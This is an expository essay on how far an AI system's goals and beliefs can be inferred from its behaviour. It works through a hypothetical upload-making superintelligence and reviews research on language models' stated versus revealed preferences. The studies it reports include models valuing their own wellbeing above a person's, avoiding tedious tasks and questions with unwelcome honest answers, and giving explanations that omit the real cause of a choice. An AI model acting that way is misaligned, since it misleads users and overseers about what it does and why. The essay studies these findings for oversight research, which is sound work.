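| 0 for every action | Follows π regardless of points | It is indifferent and merely acts as if it wanted uploads |

The AI that gets everything wrong is an example of a trick that works on any explanation. If we reverse both what an agent wants and how its planner acts on those wants, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The indifferent AI is less far-fetched because it closely resembles the learned habit in our sixth explanation.

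Moving the AI to new surroundings doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because they all predict the same behavior in any given maze. Amin and Singh could learn a great deal by putting an agent in different mazes, but they were studying a rational agent.

Even if two explanations agree about everything the AI would do, it matters to the uploads which is true. One reason is that the planner could change. If an AI hated uploads and made them by mistake, correcting its reasoning would endanger them. Another is that a real observer knows only part of the policy and has to guess the rest from what she thinks the AI wants.

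The ambiguity would also be a problem for anyone who tried to act on the AI's behalf. Suppose a steward takes over the great computer and wants to run it as the AI would have wished. He can make more uploads or delete the ones he has. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and he doesn't know which option the AI preferred, he could lose 2 points, the maximum. Tossing a coin would limit his expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that someone who can't rule out any reward function can never guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

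### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

The explanation that an AI hates uploads and makes eight billion of them by mistake sounds contrived, so we might hope to rule it out by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something.

One short instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", converts any explanation that fits the policy into the policy itself, so no such explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Equally short instructions convert the policy into any of the explanations in the table, so those are about as simple as an explanation can be. For example, suppose the policy takes a million bits to write down and each conversion takes 100 bits (both numbers are invented). Every explanation that fits then takes at least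 999,900 bits, and the ones in the table take at most 1,000,100. Similarly, a sensible explanation and its exact opposite differ in length by only a few instructions.

The lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. The argument therefore applies only to languages in which the conversions are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

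Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a human being is longer than the silly ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to give the size of every such quirk and separate her quirks from her tastes, and people disagree about where to draw that line. The policy contains none of this information, so including it makes the explanation longer.

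This part of the argument is weaker for a machine. If somebody built an AI by attaching a powerful search to a written goal, as Hanna built CelestAI, "this search with this goal" may be the shortest way to write down its policy. The true explanation would then be as simple as any other, but not much simpler, so an observer who prefers simplicity would have to choose between explanations on small differences in length. Such differences can matter, since simplicity rules often halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit. But writing the explanations in another reasonable language might reverse the differences, and the observer can't learn from the AI's behaviour which language to use.

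Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They compare the need for these assumptions to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People evidently make such assumptions about one another. When a man walks into a glass door, everyone watching agrees that he didn't want to, although a planner on which he did want to would fit his behaviour just as well. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they infer that we share assumptions we didn't get from observation. But our assumptions developed around other humans, and we can't be sure that they suit an AI.

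### Whether we can assume that a superintelligence is competent

We would naturally assume that a superintelligence plans well. If it does, we can discard every explanation of its behavior that involves planning mistakes and go back to treating it as rational.

We can partly check the AI's competence without knowing what it ultimately wants. As Bostrom argued, energy, materials, better technology and survival would help with almost any final goal, so we can judge how well the AI pursues them. For example, its power stations might run close to the physical limit, and its thousand-year building projects might finish on time. An AI that acted at random could not do this, and neither could one that looked only a step ahead, unless its reward function happened to reward each step along the way.

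Such evidence doesn't quite rule out the AI that gets everything wrong, which hates uploads but makes as many as possible. This AI would first have to gather energy, which it would also need if it were competently preventing uploads. Its only mistake would be spending that energy on uploads. Its planner would have to handle a million intermediate steps flawlessly and then get the last one backwards. Nothing in the record refutes this, but we know of no planner, human or mechanical, that fails this way. Ruling out such an AI is a modest normative assumption.

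More ordinary failings are harder to exclude. A brilliant chemist may smoke every day and wish that she didn't. We can't tell from her skill in the laboratory whether she wants to smoke, and she is also very good at getting cigarettes. Training might have left an AI with a similar compulsion to upload people, which it would satisfy very efficiently.

Even if the AI is completely competent, most of the uploads' question remains open. Its competence rules out some planners, but most of our six explanations describe AIs that plan equally well and pursue different goals.

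### Inferring biases and preferences together

Some researchers try to infer both an agent's preferences and its failings from the same behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) focused on false beliefs and on plans that people make and then abandon.

They model abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The number k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she abandons that plan and takes the $100.

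In their main example, someone walks through a small town to get lunch. One day she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. There was a nearer doughnut shop, so she probably didn't set out for doughnuts. Her route makes sense if she wanted the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Someone who knew her own weakness might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

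Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, self-knowledge and random error are, given the walks. In one test the walker ate doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long way to the café on the other. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café, which is too close to an even split to do much to confirm the program's result. In another experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had gone to the café before rated temptation as the best explanation of her route.

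The program can also confuse a bias with a mistake about the facts. If a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, the walker might have gone that way to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Some of the human judges suggested the second explanation.

None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. Evans and colleagues decided in advance which failings to consider, and a planner that always acts against its own preferences would have explained the walks equally well if they had included it. Their choice was sensible because everyone knows about temptation. They also compared the program's inferences with those of human judges, reasoning that people are good at inferring what others want in familiar situations, but nobody has experience judging superintelligences. If our AI took apart inhabited planets nearby and left richer, empty ones for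 later, a similar program could compare a taste for uploads with impatience as explanations, but it could not include a bias that nobody had thought of.

### An AI that is still learning

An agent may also make mistakes because it hasn't yet found out what it likes. A new subscriber to a film service might try comedies and westerns before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer could infer in such cases from seeing the choices but not how much the chooser enjoyed them.

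They first assume only that the learner does well in the long run, so that its average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then find out which option is best by guessing that it is whatever the learner chose last, but she can't find out how much better it is. Suppose an AI always uploads people rather than leaving them alone. This is the best it can do if uploading is worth 1 and leaving people alone is worth 0, but also if each is worth ½. If we plot each pair of values as a point on a graph, the two points are about 0.71 apart, so the observer's estimate will be at least 0.35 from one of them however long she watches.

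She can learn more if the AI's mistakes follow a known pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a noisily rational learner, like Alice, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where β has the same meaning as before and R̂ is the learner's current estimate of the action's reward. Its estimates gradually become accurate. Suppose the AI ends up building server halls 73% of the time and telescopes 27% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so a hall is worth about 1/β more to it than a telescope. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of an observer who reasons this way shrinks towards zero.

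An AI's early behavior might therefore reveal more about its preferences than its later behavior, if the record goes back that far. But the observer has to know β, because an AI with twice the β and half the rewards would develop the same habits. She also has to assume that the AI made fewer mistakes when more was at stake. If it was trying every option once to see what happened, its early choices are very weak evidence of what it liked.

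### What the AI thinks an upload is

Two AIs with different desires can also do the same thing because their beliefs differ too. For example, a guardian might want people to survive and be certain that an upload is the same person as before. A collector might want lifelike copies, prefer to be rid of the people, and be certain that an upload is a copy with nobody inside. The table gives invented values for each.

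| | Guardian | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a person surviving as an upload | 1 | −1 |
| Value of an empty copy | 0 | 1 |
| Value it sees in an upload | 1 | 1 |
| Value if it changed its mind about what uploads are | 0 | −1 |

The guardian and the collector would both upload everybody and keep the computers running. But the guardian would see no point in running the uploads if someone convinced it that they are empty, and the collector would want to switch them off if someone convinced it that they are people. A philosophical argument could therefore endanger the uploads, and they can't tell from how they are treated which argument to keep from the AI.

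Experience corrects most false beliefs. Someone who mistakes wasabi for avocado, for example, finds out when she swallows it. But it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle whether an upload is the same person, so the guardian and the collector could each keep their belief for a billion years without observing anything that contradicts it. We can't infer much about this belief from the AI's competence, which gives us reason to expect true beliefs only where false ones would make its predictions fail.

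In a world with three states and two possible actions in each, the policy of an agent that sometimes errs consists of three independent numbers, one probability for each state. From these, the observer has to infer six rewards, one for each action in each state. If she doesn't know the agent's beliefs either, she also has to infer twelve independent probabilities for where it thinks each action will lead.

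Economists usually deal with this by assuming that they know either people's rewards or their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could treat the players' rewards as known, so they could infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their rewards. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though they fit the behaviour perfectly, and they may fail to predict what people do when circumstances change.

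### Two internal models that fit the same data

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict about what an AI will do in a new environment when she doesn't know how it thinks the world works. They assume that she knows the AI's reward, that it chooses the best action according to its internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where she has watched it. They call such an AI grounded.

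In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which the AI can't tell apart. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a level that only types 1 and 4 have naturally. The table shows who does well, with the result for A before that for B.

| Type of patient | Has that blood pressure naturally | Without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
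|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | No | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | No | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | No | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Number of types that do well | | 2 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 4 / 2 |

Both models fit all observations made without the drug. But an AI with model 1 would give B to patients on the drug, and an AI with model 2 would give them A. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so she can't predict its choice, even though she knows exactly what it is trying to achieve.

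Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the condition under which she can rule out a choice. When the AI has no further information about the individual patient, it can be sure to reject A exactly when

P_B(z, Y=1) − [P_A(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_A(z)] > 0

Here z is the blood pressure that the drug produces, and Y=1 means that the patient does well. P_B(z, Y=1) is the share of all patients who both have that blood pressure naturally and do well on B, and P_A(z, Y=1) is the same for A. P_A(z) is the share who have that blood pressure naturally when they receive A. Nobody has seen how the remaining patients, 1 − P_A(z), react to the drug. For these patients, the formula uses the worst case for B, where it fails all of them, and the best case for A, where it helps all of them. If B still comes out ahead, it is better than A in every model that fits the data.

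In the example, this gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Swapping A and B gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither number is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had the right blood pressure naturally, B would need to beat A among them by only a little over 10% of all patients.

An AI's behaviour is therefore a good guide to its choices in situations like those it has already been in. For a situation that has almost never occurred, such as the arrival of a customer for the uploads, the share of familiar cases is close to zero and the formula gives about −1, the lowest possible value. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns that its surroundings have changed and nobody knows how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any choice, however much data she has.

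These results also assume that she knows the AI's reward, but the uploads don't know it. In a variation on the example, the medical AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows a patient to be healthy. The two numbers then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the AI's idea of health relates to the doctors', both fall to −1, and we can infer nothing from its behaviour about what it will do on the new drug.

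### Whether the AI thinks it is doing harm

The uploads might also want to know whether the AI believes it has harmed them. Bellot and colleagues use a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. So we would have to know what the AI thinks would have happened to each person without its action.

Suppose the AI has uploaded a random half of the population and knows that 60% of the uploads flourish, compared with 40% of the people left in their bodies. It might think that everyone who would have flourished in a body also flourishes as an upload, in which case it believes it has harmed nobody. Or it might think that uploading ruins the lives of everyone who would have flourished in a body and makes everyone else flourish, in which case it believes it has harmed 40% of the people it uploaded. Both beliefs fit the figures, and an AI with either belief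 would upload the rest of the population if it cared only about how many people flourish.

Bellot and colleagues say in their introduction that nobody can infer from an AI's behaviour alone how it views the harm it does, but their theorem shows that behaviour does limit the answer to a range, here from 0 to 40%. An observer can learn even less about fairness, by which they mean whether the AI thinks someone would have fared equally well had she belonged to another group. Any behaviour is consistent with a belief that group membership makes no difference, so an observer can never conclude that the AI means to be unfair.

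### What behaviour reveals when the goal is known

The uploads could learn much more about the AI's beliefs if they knew its goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that still pursues its goal well after enough different changes to its surroundings must have learned which things cause which. A thermostat lacks this knowledge, so if someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder.

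Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains how an observer can extract an AI's knowledge from its choices. Suppose an AI wants to cure patients and chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works with probability a, but only if a hidden condition is absent, and treatment B works with probability b, but only if the condition is present. An experimenter sets the chance α that the condition is present and tells the AI what it is. The AI expects A to succeed with probability (1 − α)a and B with probability αb, so as α rises, it switches from A to B when these are equal. If it switches at α = 0.25, then 0.75a = 0.25b, and the AI must think that B is three times as effective as A in the cases where each can work.

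Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this with many different changes, and each switch gives one more equation. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the equations are almost always enough to recover everything it knows about the causes of whatever it values. If its choices are slightly worse than perfect, that knowledge can be recovered approximately. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine its success, which is hardly true of an AI that rebuilds planets. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. The more steps an agent can handle, the more accurately its policy reveals what it expects each action to do.

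Richens and colleagues derive the model of the world from a policy and a goal, and they relate this to two other problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model. The uploads have only part of a policy, and Levine notes that even a complete one fits many different combinations of goal and model.

Suppose the AI comes across planets where people face various natural dangers. It leaves them in their bodies wherever they have more than a 70% chance of surviving, and uploads them everywhere else. If it wants only that people survive, it must think there is a 70% chance that an upload is the same person. But an AI that was certain an upload is the same person, and valued life as an upload 70% as much as life in a body, would make the same choice on every planet. To tell which of these AIs they were dealing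 with, the uploads would need evidence about its goal or its beliefs besides its choices, perhaps from its training or its internal workings.

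## What language models say they prefer and what they choose

The uploads could also ask the AI what it wanted. Researchers already ask this of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model to continue passages from an enormous collection of human writing, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Both stages affect what it writes about itself, so we can't assume that its answers describe anything beyond its training. But a language model is far easier to test than a superintelligence. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one word, and compare its answers with what it then does.

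### Choices between described outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

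The more capable models gave largely consistent answers. A model's preferences are inconsistent if it prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a car, and a car to a parrot. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found such loops in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options they sampled. The larger models also rated a gamble at close to the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, as the standard theory of rational choice requires.

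The researchers also tested whether models value some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 two-step stories in which an early situation, such as working hard for a promotion, made a good ending more or less likely. The larger models rated the early situation about as highly as its chance of leading to the good ending justified. When the researchers made the odds unrealistic, so that hard work lowered the chance of promotion, the pattern disappeared. The ratings therefore seem to depend on what a model has learned about the world as well as on the odds in the question.

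### How pairwise choices become a scale

To turn such choices into a scale, a researcher gives each option a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one option beats the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, the most common version, the probability that option i beats option j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/400))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and an option that leads by 400 points wins ten times out of eleven.

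Suppose a model picks writing a poem over writing a recipe three times out of four, and a recipe over filling in a tax form two times out of three. Odds of three to one correspond to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points, and odds of two to one to about 120 points. The poem should then lead the tax form by about 311 points, and the model should pick it over the tax form at odds of six to one, or about 86% of the time. If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If the model instead picks the tax form over the poem half the time, no set of scores will fit all three results. With hundreds of options, a program searches for the scores that make all the choices most probable.

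Mazeika and colleagues used a close relative, the Thurstonian model, in which each outcome has a bell curve of possible values instead of a single score. If outcome x has mean μₓ and spread σₓ, then

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The spread allows for outcomes that the model judges inconsistently.

Neither scale directly measures how much a model cares. If a man always takes the aisle seat but wouldn't pay a penny extra for it, the aisle seat would still have an enormous lead in Elo points. The same problem came up with the AI that never makes mistakes.

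### What the fitted scales imply about human lives

*Utility Engineering* estimated how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in another. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the value the model placed on N lives there, and then compared the curves. If two countries both have a = 1 but their values of b differ by 2.3, the model values one life in the country with the higher b as much as about ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

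By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They gave GPT-4o the same 11 countries in pairs and asked it to rate its preference. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as before. When they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

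This weakens the claim that GPT-4o holds a deep belief about the worth of Americans, since a person who thinks all lives are equal might still lean one way if someone insisted on an answer. It doesn't directly refute the figure of ten to one, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's neutral answer also isn't obviously more sincere. Its training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, and the forced question may bring out a bias that the neutral option hides. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the neutral or the forced one is more sincere.

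Mazeika and colleagues accept that a model may be indifferent even when it has to choose. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It reliably chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. The researchers therefore interpret "always A" as indifference and count it as an even split. Their scales predicted models' other choices much better when they did so.

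They also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the labels on the options, and GPT-4o's ranking hardly changed. When Khan and colleagues asked models to judge job applicants' cover letters, requiring a model to give its reasons before its rating was enough to change some of the cultural preferences that the ratings implied. A ranking can evidently stay much the same when the wording changes and still depend on which answers the researcher allows, or on what the model has to write first.

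Consistency doesn't show whose preferences a scale describes, either. Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as various American politicians and fitted scales to those answers too. The correlation, on a range from −1 to 1, was 0.98 between the scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. So one model can produce different sets of preferences on request, and the helpful assistant may be another role it plays.

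### Making the model do the task it picks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of tasks and required them to carry out the ones they picked. These choices had consequences, unlike GPT-4o's answers about a car or a parrot, which it would not receive whatever it answered. In three experiments, they tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

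The first concerned tedious work. Models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. A model might prefer short tasks in order to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed answers of the same length. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious.

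This gap grew with capability. The gap's correlation with a standard capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason in writing before they answer, and 0.58 among nine that don't, though the second figure could be chance with so few models. The more capable reasoning models also tended to choose longer creative tasks, so they weren't just saving effort.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues sorted 180 real questions from Quora into nine types, such as requests for relationship advice or troubleshooting. They also let models write about whatever they liked, then wrote 20 "leisure" questions that would call for similar answers. Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. All 20 models disliked recommending products and making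 ethical judgments. The top and bottom types were typically more than 600 points apart, and a 600-point gap means a model chooses the higher-rated type 97% of the time.

The researchers then used a larger set of 514 questions to test which features made the models more or less likely to choose a question. The table gives the average effect of each feature when the others stay the same. The last column converts that effect into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise equal question without it.

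| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the aversion to unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and here the model avoids the question instead of flattering the person who asked it. The models judged which questions had unwelcome answers, so a model might have applied that label to questions it avoided for some other reason. But the aversion also appeared when the researchers used the majority's labels. The experiment didn't test what a model does when it can't choose another question.

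The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations. A model had to choose between two tasks from different sectors and start the one it picked. To save money, the researchers cut it off after about a page, without warning it beforehand. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, retail and finance.

The models agreed more about questions than about jobs. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for sectors of the economy. Each model also wrote 20 essays on subjects of its choice. Another model described 84% of the essays as "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. But the models' interests diverged when the researchers gave them free time with a computer and web access. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while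 GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The subjects a model chooses to write about may therefore not predict what it does when it has tools.

### When the order of the options matters more than the tasks

Many models also had a strong position bias, meaning they tended to pick the first or the second option regardless of its content. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and scored the bias separately so that they could remove its effect from the task scores. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to one. If it otherwise preferred our poem to our tax form by 311 points, it would still pick the tax form about 98% of the time when the tax form came first.

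A model this biased mostly picks the first task, and its preference between the tasks has only a small effect on its choice. Its Elo scores may be accurate, but they don't help much in predicting what it will do on a particular occasion. The bias was much weaker in models that reason before they answer, perhaps because they consider both options more fully.

Position bias also complicates the claim that capable models are more consistent. Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer loops in the choices of more capable models. But they counted loops in the raw choices, where position bias can create them. When they left out the models with the strongest bias, the trend weakened somewhat for the Quora questions and was too weak to distinguish from chance for the GDPval tasks. They prefer to keep those models in, arguing that a model whose choices go in circles is inconsistent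 whatever the reason. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but to know whether capable models have clearer wants, we need to separate loops caused by a confused ranking from loops caused by a habit of answering "A".

### Whether training explains these preferences

Wang and colleagues argue that some of the preferences they found are "emergent", meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Models avoid tedious work, although companies want them to do it because customers will pay for it. They prefer reflecting on an abstract topic to helping fix a computer, although companies train them heavily on coding. They also avoid real estate, and nobody seems to have had a reason to teach them that.

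This is a good argument that nobody set out to create these preferences, but training may have created them anyway. People complain about boring work in much of the writing that models learn from. A model that has learned to continue such writing might avoid Roman numerals because a person would. The researchers could not test this because they had no access to models before their training as assistants. They also acknowledge that the dislike of real estate may be a response to some other feature that the tasks in that sector share and the labels miss.

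Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs its own tests, but only on Claude models. According to Wang and colleagues, the system cards (reports Anthropic publishes on its models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include revealed preferences about five properties of a task: how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it involves. In the wider sample, models from many companies preferred questions with helpful answers and avoided those with harmful ones. Developers deliberately train for both, so these preferences are the weakest evidence about whether a model has wants of its own.

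### What a free choice can reveal

Economists who study choice often pay people according to what they choose, so that nobody gains by misreporting what they like. Wang and colleagues argue that their design works the same way, except that the model's stake is the task it will have to do. But the task is a stake only if it matters to the model which one it does, and that is part of what we are trying to find out.

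The researchers avoid the problem by defining a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. The models plainly have preferences in that sense. The definition is close to Stalnaker's account of desire, and the example of the man who turns on every radio he sees raises the same objection to it. A model that picks leisure questions may want to answer them, or it may only be disposed to type the letter next to them.

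The model also gives up almost nothing by choosing. Its choice can therefore show which task it prefers but not how strongly, just as a guest's choice at a free buffet shows which cake she prefers but not whether she would cross the street for it. To measure the strength of the preference, researchers could offer the model either a leisure question with some temperatures to convert or a troubleshooting question with none, and raise the number of temperatures until the model switched. We applied the same test to our AI with the empty planet. The experiment on tedious work comes closest, because it varies the amount of work, but it never makes the model trade one kind of task for another.

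Wang and colleagues mention two relevant studies. In one, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play a game for points in which the highest score carried a penalty, such as being shut down. In the other, Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by appealing to the preferences they had expressed, and found no reliable effect, though the models may already have been doing their best. But if a model doesn't do anything more to satisfy a preference, that preference is much narrower than what we usually mean by wanting something.

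### The gap between principles and scenarios

A more direct way to judge a model's statements is to compare them with its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) first asked models about a general principle and then described situations in which it applied. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also said that a self-driving car should swerve to hit one person instead of five, but that the car should not swerve to hit two people instead of five.

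The researchers measured the gap by comparing how often a model endorsed a principle with how often its choices followed it. If a model endorsed the principle in nine phrasings out of ten but followed it in five situations out of ten, the gap would be 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out.

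Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. Someone can accept one death to save five and still refuse to accept two deaths. In another test, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, which isn't about the model's own preferences. Wang and colleagues object more broadly that the "revealed" choices were answers about imaginary situations, and that the model had no reason to think it was steering a real car. By their standard, Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of stated preference.

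A model can give a plausible reason for its choice and leave out the fact that changed it. In one example, GPT-4.1 chose a very attractive partner over a richer one when it played a man called Peter, but chose the richer one when it played a woman called Kate with the same looks and income. When the researchers asked it to explain Kate's choice, it mentioned compatibility and financial stability but not that Kate was a woman, which was the important difference between the two cases.

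### How the way of asking changes the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how much the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose depends on which answers they are allowed to give. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and ranked the values from the answers. They then gave the models dilemmas in which these values conflicted, and ranked the values again from the models' choices. The correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

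When a model had to choose every time, the results varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the values it stated and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. The researchers then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the questions about values, but not to the dilemmas, and excluded these neutral answers from the analysis. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose to about 0.7. Apparently, the model had been answering arbitrarily when it had no firm preference, and those answers had obscured the firm preferences it did have.

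When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Suppose a model answers "depends" in 2,900 of 3,000 dilemmas. Its ranking of 16 values then rests on the remaining 100, which may be too few to rank them reliably. The model may also have no general ranking of its values, just as many people couldn't say whether they value honesty above kindness without knowing more about the situation. A low correlation in this case therefore doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

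So the same model can seem to follow its values or ignore them, depending on how researchers ask. These dilemmas were also hypothetical, so we learn more from the study about how to ask than about what a model would do if its choice had consequences.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and the choices of all the Claude models moved further away.

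### Checking a model's account of its own priorities

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from models that are precise enough to check against their individual decisions. Four models were given a patient's details and had to either decide whether the patient had a certain condition or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked each model how likely the condition was and how bad it considered each kind of mistake.

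If we leave out deferral, a model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever the probability that the patient is ill, p, is above 0.2. At that point, the expected harm of diagnosing illness, 1 − p, equals the expected harm of ruling it out, 4p. If the model says that a missed illness is ten times as bad, it should start diagnosing illness at about 0.09. If it doesn't do so until p reaches 0.2, it has misdescribed its own decisions.

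All four models exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. The table shows how often their decisions matched the weights they stated for these two errors in general terms, and how often they matched the weights the researchers inferred from the decisions.

| Model | Decisions that match its stated costs | Decisions that match the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
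| GPT-5 with little reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5 with much reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their behaviour easy to match. Even so, a model's description of its priorities was a poor guide to its decisions. Asking about the particular case helped two models slightly and made DeepSeek R1's report worse.

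To infer the costs, Yamin and colleagues needed the probability each model assigned to the illness, which they could get only by asking. Their check on the models' stated preferences therefore relied on the models' stated beliefs. In their tests, random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by no more than 2.5%, and asking for the probabilities in other ways gave similar results. But a model that always acted as if illness were more likely than it reported would look like a model that put more weight on not missing an illness. We saw the same ambiguity in the AI that spent 10 units on comfort in case a buyer turned up.

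The researchers also told models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. When GPT-5 reasoned only a little, its decisions moved the wrong way in a quarter of the tests. An AI that sincerely reports following an instruction may therefore be following it only roughly.

### When a statement is evidence

An AI's statement supports one explanation of its conduct if the AI would be more likely to make that statement under that explanation than under the others. Training can remove this difference in likelihood. If a company trains every model to say that it values all lives equally, biased and unbiased models will both say so, and we can't use the statement to tell them apart.

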